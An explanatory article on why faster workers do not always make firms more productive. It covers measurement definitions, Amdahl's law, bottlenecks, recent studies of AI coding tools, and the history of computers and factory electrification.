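# Productivity paradoxes in large organisations: why faster workers do not always make faster firms, and what the evidence says about AI

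## What firm productivity measures, and how a gain in one task can be lost

A productivity paradox occurs when a new tool greatly speeds up the people who use it but adds little to their organisation's output. In an often-cited remark from 1987, the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists now ask whether the same is true of artificial intelligence.

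Software is an unusually clear recent example because each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using data from 2022 to 2026. They compared developers who took up AI coding tools with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. Among those who had used every generation of tool, from automatic line completion to agents that work unattended, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases (versions of the software available to users) rose by 30%.

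The developers did nearly three times as much of the work the tools help with most, but shipped less than a third more. Both figures can be right because they count different things, and customers don't pay for commits. To explain the gap, we need to know what a firm's productivity is and how work moves through the firm.

### Output per hour

Labour productivity is output divided by the labour used to produce it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, divides real output (output adjusted for price changes) by hours worked. For large parts of the economy, it measures output as value added, which is the value of what firms sell minus the energy, materials and services they bought to make it. Economists who study single firms often make the same calculation from company accounts, but divide by the number of workers when they have no record of hours. This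 can mislead, because if staff work 10% longer and produce the same amount, output per worker is unchanged while output per hour falls by about 9%.

Two details of these definitions matter for AI. First, the bureau counts coffee breaks, paid travel between job sites and machine downtime as hours worked, but not paid holidays. An employee who finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour chatting therefore does not change measured productivity. Second, value added deducts the cost of services a firm buys, so a subscription to an AI assistant lowers the firm's measured output before any time it saves has raised it. Software that the firm owns counts as investment and is not deducted. The OECD warns in *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) that cloud computing shifts the line between bought services and investment, and that statisticians may undercount investment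 in AI as a result.

Total factor productivity, which the OECD calls multifactor productivity, compares output with labour and capital combined. The bureau's *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* gives an example. Alice's ten workers dig a mile of trench a day by hand, and Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so their total factor productivity is equal. Carlos, also with two workers and an excavator, digs a mile and a half a day. He gets more from the same inputs as Bob, perhaps because of better scheduling, training or management, but the measure does not show why.

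The growth of total factor productivity is the growth of output, minus the growth of capital times capital's share of income, minus the growth of labour times labour's share. Suppose a firm's output grows by 3%, its capital by 4% and its hours by 1%, and labour receives two thirds of the income. Total factor productivity has grown by 3 − 4/3 − 2/3, which is 1%. Labour productivity, or output per hour, has grown by 2%, and half of that came from more equipment per hour. A firm that spends heavily on computing can therefore raise output per hour without becoming better at turning inputs into output.

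Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain, so it includes measurement errors. It still matters because firms differ so much. The economist Chad Syverson reports that some producers get at least twice as much output as others from the same measured inputs. The way a firm organises its work could explain much of a gap that large.

### Throughput, lead time and the bottleneck

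Productivity figures describe a whole firm over a quarter or a year. People who run a process track two narrower measures. Throughput is the number of finished units a team or firm delivers in a given period. Lead time is the time from a request to its delivery, including waiting.

Studies define lead time and throughput differently, which makes the studies harder to compare. DORA, a research programme on how software teams deliver, treats lead time as a measure of throughput and counts it from when a developer commits a change to when the change is running for users (Harvey, *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*). If developers commit when they finish writing, this lead time excludes the writing and any wait before it. A tool that sped up only the writing would then leave DORA's lead time unchanged.

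"Finished" also needs a careful definition. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, which concerns computer chip design, Wang (2026) treats a change accepted by a responsible reviewer as the unit that matters. AI agents can produce more candidate designs than engineers and testing machines can inspect, and Wang argues that the number of accepted changes can then fall even as the number of candidates rises.

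A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the throughput of a whole process. Eliyahu Goldratt's factory novel *The Goal* did much to popularise the idea. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' guide to the novel, an adviser named Jonah uses the word for any resource whose capacity is no greater than the demand on it. Several steps in one process could meet that test, but only the one with the least capacity relative to demand limits the throughput of the whole process.

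If a software team's developers can write ten changes a week, its reviewers can check six, and its operations staff can release eight, the team delivers six changes a week. A tool that doubled the developers' speed would leave that number at six. Doubling the reviewers' capacity instead would raise it to eight, with the operations staff as the new bottleneck. Economists call steps like these complements, or weak links, because the product needs all of them and extra capacity in one cannot make up for a shortage in another.

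### Amdahl's law

For example, a software change might take 10 working days from request to release. A developer spends two of those days writing it, and the other eight go on waiting for somebody to pick up the request, then on review, testing and approval.

A change takes 10 days, two of which are spent on writing. A tool that makes the writing five times faster cuts those two days to 0.4 and the total to 8.4, so the change arrives 1.19 times faster. If writing took no time, the total would be 8 days, or 1.25 times faster, which is the most any writing tool could achieve here. Halving the other eight days, without speeding up the writing, would cut the total to six days, or 1.67 times faster.

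The general formula is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original total time that the improved step took, and s is the number of times faster that step becomes. In the example p is 0.2 and s is 5. As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Share of total time (p) | Step 2 times faster | Step 5 times faster | Step 20 times faster | Step instant |
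|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 10.00 |

In the top row, making the step 20 times faster instead of 5 times faster adds almost nothing to the overall gain. The gain varies much more down the table, as the step's share of the whole changes, so a speed-up in one step is hard to interpret without knowing that share. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has reported a speed-up of as much as 50 times in one selected workflow, but Wang objects that such figures do not measure an equal cut in the time it takes to deliver a chip. Wang calculates that if a step makes up a fifth of the whole and runs 20 times faster, the whole runs 1.235 times faster.

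The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. In the paper, Amdahl argued against building computers out of many processors working side by side. Some 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were "housekeeping", the management of data, which seemed to have to run one after another. Amdahl thought that special-purpose machines might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size. The remaining housekeeping would limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors worked on the rest. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was wasted without nearly equal progress on the sequential part.

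The law assumes that the amount of work stays fixed, which is often untrue in firms. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI agents, cites the standard counterpoint from the computer scientist John Gustafson that the extra capacity can be used to do more work in the same time. In the example, a developer could spend the same two days writing and produce five times as much. If everything else still took eight days, ten days would now deliver what used to take 18 (ten of writing plus eight of everything else), a speed-up of 1.8 rather than 1.19. But if review, testing and approval grow in proportion to the code, the old process would have taken 50 days and the new one takes 42, so the speed-up is again 1.19. The gain therefore depends largely on whether checking takes longer when there is more to check, as it usually does for code that a person has to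 read.

The law also assumes that the other steps take as long as before. The tool in the example saves 1.6 days, so if the code needs more than 1.6 extra days of checking and repair, the whole process becomes slower.

### The same logic for cost

The same rule applies to money, but the share that matters is the task's share of cost. If the staff who write code, reports or contracts account for 30% of a firm's payroll and spend 30% of their hours writing, then writing costs 9% of payroll. A tool that halves writing time saves 4.5% of labour cost, and even one that eliminated writing time would save 9%. If payroll is half of the firm's total costs, halving writing time saves about 2.25% of total costs, before the firm has paid for the tool.

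The 4.5% is a potential saving, which the firm realises only if it pays for fewer hours or fills the freed hours with work that is worth as much. Many forecasts for whole economies use the same kind of calculation, multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect by the average saving on each. According to the OECD, the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast of this kind adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years, while the OECD's own modelling for the G7 countries gives 0.2 to 1.3 points. The estimates differ mainly because forecasters disagree about the inputs and about how many firms will adopt the tools and how fast.

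### Faster delivery and more delivery

Faster writing can reduce the labour cost of a change by much more than it shortens the lead time. For example, if the two days of writing take 16 hours of a developer's attention, and review, testing and approval take only four hours of anybody's attention, spread over eight days of mostly waiting, the change takes 20 hours of work. Writing five times faster cuts this to 7.2 hours, a factor of 2.8, but the change arrives only 1.19 times sooner because most of the lead time is waiting, which takes almost no labour.

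The 12.8 hours that the developer saves raise throughput only if the next steps can handle more changes. In the team whose reviewers can check six changes a week, the reviewers have no spare capacity. Customers get each change a day and a half sooner, which may please them and even win business, but the firm still delivers six changes a week with the same staff. Its labour productivity is therefore unchanged unless customers pay more for speed.

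Throughput can also improve more than lead time. If writing had been the bottleneck, with developers able to finish only four changes a week, a tool that made writing five times faster would have raised throughput from four to six, a factor of 1.5. Amdahl's law limits the improvement in lead time to a factor of 1.25, but it does not limit throughput.

Little's law, a rule from factory management, links the two quantities. According to the teaching handout *Process Terminology*, the time a unit spends in the process equals the number of unfinished units times the average time between completions. A team that delivers six changes a week and has 12 under way therefore takes two weeks to finish each one. If its developers work faster and start more changes, but the same reviewers still clear only six a week, unfinished changes will accumulate. Once 18 are under way, each will take three weeks,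 so customers will wait longer even though the developers are faster.

### Six places where a gain can be lost

Between the faster task and the firm's output per hour, a gain can disappear in six places.

1. The worker keeps the time, as slack, as a shorter day or as more care over the same job.
2. The task is a small share of the work, so even a very large speed-up barely changes the total.
3. The output waits for the next step, because somebody else's capacity sets the pace.
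4. Checking and coordination grow, and eat up the hours that the tool saved.
5. Customers do not want more of what the firm can now produce.
6. The statistics miss it, so that the gain exists but nobody records it.

Amdahl's law explains why speeding up a small part of the work yields only a small gain, and bottlenecks explain why faster work can end up waiting at the next stage. The other four ways of losing a gain involve people and measurement, and arithmetic alone cannot explain them.

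Workers have reasons to hide the time they save. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, a trade-press review of the research, observes that anyone who admits to needing three hours for a task that used to take five invites a heavier workload. Keeping the saved time may well be good for the worker, and it may improve the work in ways that show up later, but it does not raise output per hour in the meantime.

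The growth of checking is harder to see because average task times can hide it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that handles tasks either by hand or by reviewing AI drafts. With AI, the human time per task is the time spent on review, plus repair whenever an error slips through. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, reviewing an AI draft takes 15 minutes, and one draft in ten later needs four hours of repair. The average falls from 60 minutes to 39, which would look like a clear success in a survey of average times. But one task in ten now takes more than four hours, and because long jobs delay the work behind them, the queue can lengthen even as the average job gets shorter.

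Their model also implies that reviewers under pressure will rationally check less, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. This result is theoretical, not measured, but firms can check whether review and expected repair together take less human time than doing the job by hand, which the speed of the first draft does not show.

Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications had risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Customers' total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. The data don't show whether the extra applications were poor or customers had not found them yet. Inside a large firm, the customer is often another department, and the same problem can arise when staff write longer reports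 that the other department doesn't finish reading.

The statistical problem differs from the others because the value exists but is not recorded. When a firm introduces a new technology, it spends staff time on training, cleaning up data and redesigning how work gets done. Economists call this intangible investment. Company and national accounts mostly do not count it as investment, so the hours count as labour but what they produce does not count as output. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or fall at first and rise later, a path that economists call the J-curve. A new international accounting standard, agreed in 2025, covers more of these assets, including data and AI, but the OECD does not expect figures on that basis for enough countries before the early 2030s. One weakness of the J-curve explanation is that, for some years, the figures look the same for a firm that is building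 something valuable and a firm that is wasting its money.

### How a study can show that the tool made the difference

Firms that adopt AI early tend to differ from those that do not. If they are larger or better run, they would probably have grown faster anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of AI. Researchers have three main ways to deal with this.

A randomised trial assigns the tool by lottery, so any other differences between the people who got it and the people who did not are due to chance. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. This removes whatever affected both groups, provided the two would have moved in parallel without the tool. An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by pushing people towards using the tool, so researchers can use it to measure the effect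 of the use it produced.

Studies often combine these methods. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes three trials of an AI coding assistant among nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. A lottery decided who got access, but a developer with access may never open the tool, so the researchers used the lottery as an instrument for actual use. Without a lottery, researchers have to assume that adopters and the comparison group would have moved in parallel had neither adopted the tool, and careful studies test this assumption. Demirer and colleagues checked that their adopters and comparison group had been on the same path before adoption. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools that contain no AI, as a placebo.

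Random assignment is getting harder to carry out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in a trial published in 2025 that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI on code they knew well. When it revised its results in February 2026, newer data pointed towards a speed-up. By then, The Decoder explains, it had become hard to recruit a representative comparison group, because the developers who gain most from the tools are the least willing to work without them.

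Most trials give an AI tool to some workers within a firm and compare them with colleagues who lack it. If the workers with the tool send twice as many changes to the same reviewers, everyone's work waits longer, including the comparison group's. Because both groups share this delay, it doesn't show up in the difference between them. The study can then report a large, real difference between the groups even though the firm is delivering no more than before. Detecting that loss requires comparing whole teams or whole firms, which is far more expensive and needs many more people to distinguish a modest effect from random variation.

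## Computers in American companies: the original paradox and how far it was resolved

Economists have studied the effects of computers on whole firms for longer than those of any other office technology. American companies began buying computers in large numbers in the 1970s, and researchers have looked for productivity gains in company accounts, industry data and national statistics. They found hardly any gain for the first two decades or so, then a large one in the second half of the 1990s. Economists still disagree about how much of that gain came from using computers and how much from making them.

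### Slower growth, more computers

US output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at the earlier rate and about 58 years at the later one. Growth in total factor productivity also slowed, from 2.2% a year to 0.3%.

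In *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993), Brynjolfsson estimated that computing power in the American economy had risen more than a hundredfold since 1970. He cites figures from the economist Stephen Roach, who found that the productivity problem was concentrated among information workers (roughly, office staff), who used most of that computing power. Their output per worker fell by 6.6% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per production worker rose by 16.9%.

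Solow made his remark in the *New York Times Book Review* in 1987. In the less famous sentence before it, he wrote that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with "a slowing-down of productivity growth" everywhere, including Japan. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) quotes both sentences. Growth in the United States then slowed further. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, puts the rise in output per hour between 1988 and 1996 at 0.83% a year.

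Computers are not to blame for this slowdown, which started before firms had many of them. By David's figures, total factor productivity grew by 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. A calculation by Brynjolfsson also suggests that the effect of computers would be hard to see in national figures. By the early 1990s the stock of information technology equalled about 10% of a year's national output. If it earned a return of 20%, it raised output by 2%. Firms had taken about 30 years to build up that stock, so it had added less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year. Later estimates put the contribution in the 1970s and 1980s nearer 0.3 points a year, still small compared with a slowdown of about two points.

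Studies of particular industries and businesses were harder to explain away. The economist Gary Loveman studied data on 60 business units and found that computers had added approximately nothing to output over five years. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt used data for all of US manufacturing and estimated that an extra dollar spent on information technology brought in about 80 cents. A smaller study by Peter Weill found gains where firms used computers to process transactions, but none where they used them for email or sales support. These results suggested that many firms had spent too much on information technology.

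### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson sorted the explanations on offer into mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement.

Mismeasurement means the gains exist but do not show up in the statistics. A clothing firm that uses computers to offer more colours and sizes gives its customers something they value, but its unit costs rise and it looks less productive in the statistics. Cash machines could lower banks' measured productivity, because customers who used them wrote fewer cheques, and cheques were counted as output. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon corrected for such errors in finance, insurance and property, which raised that sector's measured productivity growth by 2.3 percentage points a year between 1973 and 1987.

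According to the lag explanation, people and organisations need time to learn a complicated technology. Many executives in one survey expected to wait up to five years for an investment in computers to pay off.

Redistribution means that one firm gains at the expense of others. A company that uses computers to win customers from its rivals may make large profits while total output does not change.

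The mismanagement explanation is that managers bought systems that were not worth the cost, let the saved time turn into slack, or kept habits that made sense only when information was scarce. For example, gathering all the available facts before deciding was sensible in 1960, but could bring a company to a halt once computers supplied far more facts. Brynjolfsson warned that faster computers created bottlenecks at each person in the chain, and that spending more on technology would not help until firms dealt with those bottlenecks.

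Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement probably accounted for the largest part of the puzzle. The four explanations imply different results, and some can be tested with company data. If computers only redistributed profits, firms that bought more of them would do better than their rivals, but the industry as a whole would not improve. If managers were wasting the money, heavy buyers would do no better than other firms, even after many years. If firms were slow to learn how to use computers, heavy buyers would do better only after a delay. If the problem was mismeasurement, what customers pay for variety or speed ought to show in a firm's sales, even where national price statistics treat the higher price as inflation.

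### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Much of the case for lags came from history. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the electric motor. In 1900, about twenty years after Thomas Edison's light bulb and first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Manufacturing productivity took off only once their share reached half, around 1920 (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

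*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories ran on steam or water power. A single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were working. If a main shaft broke, everything in the room stopped until somebody mended it.

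The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the rest of the equipment. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, engineers placed the motors in the basement near the engines they replaced and belted them to the existing shafts. One of these motors drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but shafts and belts still carried that power to the looms.

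This changed little because power was a small share of a factory's costs. Fuel accounted for between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of the product. Some plants went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, which typically saved 20 to 25% of their coal. Even a 25% saving on a 3% share lowered total costs by less than 1%. Driving the machinery, including belts, oil and labour, made up less than a tenth of total cost and probably nearer a twentieth, so even free power would have been a modest gain.

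In these terms, putting a separate motor on every machine looked like a poor bargain, because the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor for the whole group. But once no machine depended on a shaft, managers could arrange machines in the order in which work passed through them, and cranes could travel overhead where belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on electric driving and found that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and manufacturers with disappointing results had less reason to report them at engineering meetings. Still, the reported gains were far larger than any possible saving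 on power.

A firm needed a different building to get the full benefit of electric power. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) describe the factories of the 1920s as mostly single-storey, with lighter walls that no longer had to support heavy shafting and room to move machines without shutting the plant. Few owners would knock down a working factory to build one of these. They waited until the old plant wore out, power became cheap and the investment boom of the 1920s made new construction attractive. Output per hour in manufacturing rose by 72% between 1919 and 1929, compared with 12% in the previous ten years, according to figures that Devine reproduces. David and Wright found that multifactor productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

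They also warn against giving motors all the credit. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. These changes in the labour market happened at the same time as the move to new factories, and the two probably reinforced each other.

More recent research has challenged the idea of a long lag. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, in counties near and far from early hydroelectric plants, from 1890 to 1940. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, the industries that needed a lot of power were already pulling ahead by 1900, and they changed their mix of workers and equipment within about ten years. National gains were slow because most places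 had no cheap electricity. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, found that North Carolina factories that electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

This evidence suggests that factory owners reorganised fairly quickly once it was profitable, and that much of the delay David described was a wait for cheap power. If the same was true of computers, the machines of the 1970s and 1980s were too expensive and too limited to be worthwhile for most buyers. In both accounts firms have to reorganise, but the accounts differ on how long a firm that starts today should expect to wait for the gains.

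### What company data showed

By the early 1990s researchers had better data on individual firms, and the results changed. Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in *Beyond Computation*, review studies of more than 300 large American firms between 1988 and 1992. The studies estimated how a firm's output varied with its ordinary capital, labour and computers. Each dollar's worth of computers was associated with more than 60 cents of extra output a year. Because computers lose their value quickly, a firm had to recover about 42 cents a year on each dollar to break even. The returns were still well above that level, so either firms were passing up easy profits by buying too few computers, or they were paying other costs that the data did not contain.

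A third possibility is that good firms buy more computers. Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske had found that plants using advanced equipment were more productive, but that they had often been so before installing it. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, the estimated effect of computers fell by about half. They took this as a sign that slow-changing habits of organisation affect how much a firm gains from its computers, but a sceptic could conclude that half of the apparent effect came from the firm and not the technology. Attempts to isolate the effect with instrumental variables mostly produced larger estimates, though Brynjolfsson and Hitt admit that good instruments are scarce.

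*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. It compared changes in each firm's stock of computers with changes in its productivity over the same period. Over one year, the computers contributed roughly what they cost, which is a normal return. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large.

They argue that a one-year comparison captures only the direct effect of the equipment, whereas over several years a firm also retrains people and redesigns procedures around it. The longer figure therefore measures the computers together with everything the firm did to make them useful, which may have cost several times as much as the computers, so it does not mean that a dollar of hardware alone eventually returns five times as much. Part of the pattern could also be statistical. If the records of a firm's computers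 contain random errors, those errors distort the small changes of a single year much more than the changes over seven. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that managers were wasting the money, since wasted spending does not usually produce a high return years later.

### New machines, old habits

The company that Brynjolfsson and Hitt call MacroMed, a large maker of medical products, shows why the wait can be long. It bought computer-controlled machines to offer more variety and switch quickly between products. Management knew the equipment required other changes and listed them: ending piece rates, having workers schedule their own machines, and increasing teamwork and contact with customers and suppliers.

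The factory still fell well short of what management had expected. Investigators found that well-meaning production workers were running the new machines by the old rules, which the machines were flexible enough to allow. One worker explained that productivity depended on never stopping a machine to change products. That had been excellent advice for the old equipment, which took a long time to reset. On the new equipment it wasted the added flexibility and left piles of half-finished goods between production steps.

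Management eventually set up the equipment at a new site with a handpicked group of young employees who did not know the old practices. Output improved so much that the company painted the factory windows black so competitors could not look in. This is only one company, chosen because it makes a good story, and the new group may have been better workers in other ways. But the example is convincing because the bottleneck was specific. Everybody had learned a rule of thumb when it was correct and kept following it after it no longer was.

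Evidence from a larger number of firms points in a similar direction. Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt surveyed about 400 large companies on who made decisions. Companies with more information technology gave more authority to individuals and teams, employed more educated staff and screened applicants more carefully. This could simply be because some managers adopt every new idea, so the researchers also compared productivity. Firms in the top half for both computers and decentralised decisions were on average 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one of the two.

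This is some of the best evidence from the period for the claim that approvals hold back large firms. When staff must send decisions upwards, more work waits for a manager's approval, and faster information does little to shorten that wait. However, the survey did not measure these delays. Decentralised companies also had better-educated workers, and a correlation across 400 firms cannot separate the effect of quicker decisions from that of hiring people who make better ones.

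### The revival of 1995 to 2004

National productivity growth sped up while economists were debating the firm-level results. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2000. Fast growth continued until about 2004.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, used growth accounting to divide the increase in productivity between equipment and efficiency. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published their results, which compare 1996–1999 with 1991–1995.

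| Source of the rise in growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More computers, software and communications equipment in use | 0.45 |
| Greater efficiency in producing information technology | 0.37 |
| Greater efficiency in the rest of the economy | 0.30 |
| Other | −0.10 |
| Total rise | 1.04 |

Information technology accounts for the top two rows, or about four fifths of the total. Whelan (2002) credited computers with all of the improvement. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2008), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, recall that early studies judged information technology relatively unimportant, and that economists came to see it as a main source of growth only after the investment boom of the late 1990s.

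The table shows less about reorganisation than it may seem to. The 0.45 depends as much on an assumption as on data, because growth accounting counts the computers and assumes that each earns a normal return. If firms earned more than that by redesigning their work, the excess would appear in the row for the rest of the economy, mixed with every other improvement. The extra returns that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found in company accounts could therefore be at most part of that row's 0.30.

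The effect of computers on ordinary business was easiest to see in retailing. In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, credited retailing with nearly a quarter of the acceleration in national productivity growth. Large chains used barcode and stock data to run warehouses, deliveries and shelves as one system. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe how Procter & Gamble received data directly from retailers' checkouts, restocked their shelves daily, and ended the special promotions that had led shops to hoard soap powder. The data links would have been much less useful if the promotions had continued.

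Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan followed individual American shops through the 1990s and found that nearly all of the growth in retail productivity came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. Existing shops improved very little. The new shops often belonged to national chains, and like the factories of the 1920s and the second MacroMed plant, they were set up from the start to work in the new way. An industry can therefore become much more productive while most of the organisations in it hardly change, provided customers can go elsewhere.

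Europe bought computers in the same years but had no comparable revival in productivity. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen investigated this difference in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) by comparing workplaces in Britain owned by American multinationals with those owned by other multinationals. All faced the same regulations and could buy the same computers, but the American-owned workplaces got more output from their information technology, particularly in the industries that had led the revival in the United States. British workplaces also became more productive in their use of computers after American companies took them over, but not after takeovers by other foreign companies. The paper attributes most of the advantage to how American firms managed people, including stricter practices on hiring, promotion, rewards and dismissal.

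Buyers choose which firms to take over, so the takeovers were not random. But the comparison rules out several rival explanations, such as American geography, American customers and looser American planning law. The new American owners brought their way of running a business with them.

### The case against

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the most persistent critic of the idea that computers had transformed ordinary business. In a draft of their study, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) summarise his view that productivity had soared in the industries that made computers, but that there was little evidence of extra growth in the industries that used them. A bank or an insurer can buy better computers for less money each year, and its output per hour may rise as a result, even if its staff are no better organised.

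Brynjolfsson and Hitt's reply was based on price statistics. Suppose an insurer spends the same amount on computers every year while their price, adjusted for quality, halves over two years. The national accounts then record that the insurer uses twice as many computers, so it must produce more to keep its measured total factor productivity from falling, just because computers have become cheaper. A different price index would credit less of the productivity gain to computer makers and more to users, without changing the total. This weakens any confident claim about how the gain was divided, but gives no reason to think that the users' share was large.

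The challenge from Acemoglu and colleagues is more awkward because it uses data up to 2009. They compared manufacturing industries by the share of investment that went on computers. Over the whole period, industries that were one standard deviation more computer-intensive raised output per worker by about 10% more per decade. When they left out the industries that made computers, the difference peaked at a few percentage points in the late 1990s and had vanished by 2009.

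They also examined the source of the gains they did find. If computers cut a firm's costs, the firm should be able to lower its prices and sell more. But in computer-intensive industries, output fell relative to the rest of manufacturing from the 1990s, and output per worker rose only because employment fell even faster. They found the same pattern when they measured technology by the use of 17 kinds of advanced equipment, such as computer-controlled machine tools and robots. On that measure, output per worker did grow faster in the 1980s and 1990s, but the advantage stopped growing after 1999.

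One possible explanation is that the gains came outside manufacturing, in retail, wholesale and banking. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this, but note that earlier work by Kevin Stiroh had found the acceleration of the 1990s at least as strong inside manufacturing. Another possible explanation is imports. Three of the same economists, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, showed in other work that Chinese competition badly hurt parts of American manufacturing in those years, and an industry can lose sales to imports however well it uses its computers. That might explain falling output, but it doesn't explain the missing productivity gains.

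Comparing industries also hides differences between the firms within them. If well-organised firms gained from computers at their rivals' expense, Brynjolfsson and Hitt would find a strong effect among firms, Acemoglu and colleagues would find a weak one among industries, and both could be right. Brynjolfsson proposed this redistribution explanation in 1993, and the firm-level evidence never ruled it out.

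The revival ended after about 2004, when American productivity growth fell back to roughly its pre-1995 rate. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh had forecast that private-sector productivity would grow by around 2.5% a year over the next decade, but it grew much more slowly, as Gordon had expected. Firms kept buying computers and writing software throughout, so whatever they gained between 1995 and 2004 looks more like a one-time increase in productivity than a permanent rise in its growth rate.

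### The productivity J-curve

In 1993, Brynjolfsson pointed out that firms record spending on training and software as a cost in the year they pay it, although the benefits last for years. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, turned this point into a general model of the J-curve, the dip and later rise in measured productivity that unrecorded investment can cause.

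An invented firm illustrates the mechanism. It has 100 workers, each producing one unit of output a year. The firm installs a new computer system and, for two years, takes ten people off their usual work to redesign procedures, clean up data and train their colleagues. From the third year, everyone is back at their usual work and each produces 1.08 units a year. The last column of the table counts the reorganisation as investment, valued at its cost of one unit per person-year.

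| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Recorded output per worker | Output per worker, counting the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 20%, although the firm never became less productive and its actual improvement was 8%. Even 8% overstates the improvement, because some of it is the return on 20 person-years of investment. An economist who does not know about the investment will count no extra capital and attribute the whole 8% to total factor productivity.

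The dip lasts as long as the investment keeps growing. If the firm starts a bigger project in the third year and assigns 17 people to it, the other 83 produce 1.08 units each, or just under 90 in total. Recorded output per worker is 0.90 for a third year, so the system looks like a failure even though everyone who uses it has become more productive. Brynjolfsson described this masking effect for computers, on which firms were spending more every year.

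Nobody observes the size of the hidden investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang estimated it from share prices. Among the largest American companies between 1987 and 1994, each dollar of computer capital was associated with $5 to $20 of stock market value, compared with about $1 for each dollar of ordinary capital. If investors were valuing the companies' assets correctly, each dollar of computers came with $4 to $19 of other assets. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices in a similar way to calculate that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official figure if the national accounts had counted the intangible assets that go with computers and software.

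Share prices are an unreliable measure of intangible assets because they also rise when a company has little competition or unusually good managers, and such companies may buy more computers. Investors valued a dollar of computers $2 to $5 more in companies that were one standard deviation more decentralised. This supports the intangible-assets explanation, since it is hard to see why market power alone would produce that difference. But good managers might both delegate and buy computers, so management quality remains a possible explanation.

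If the invented firm had wasted its money, its recorded output per worker would still be 0.90 in years 1 and 2, but it would return only to 1.00 in year 3. Until then, defenders of the investment can say that the firm is still in the dip.

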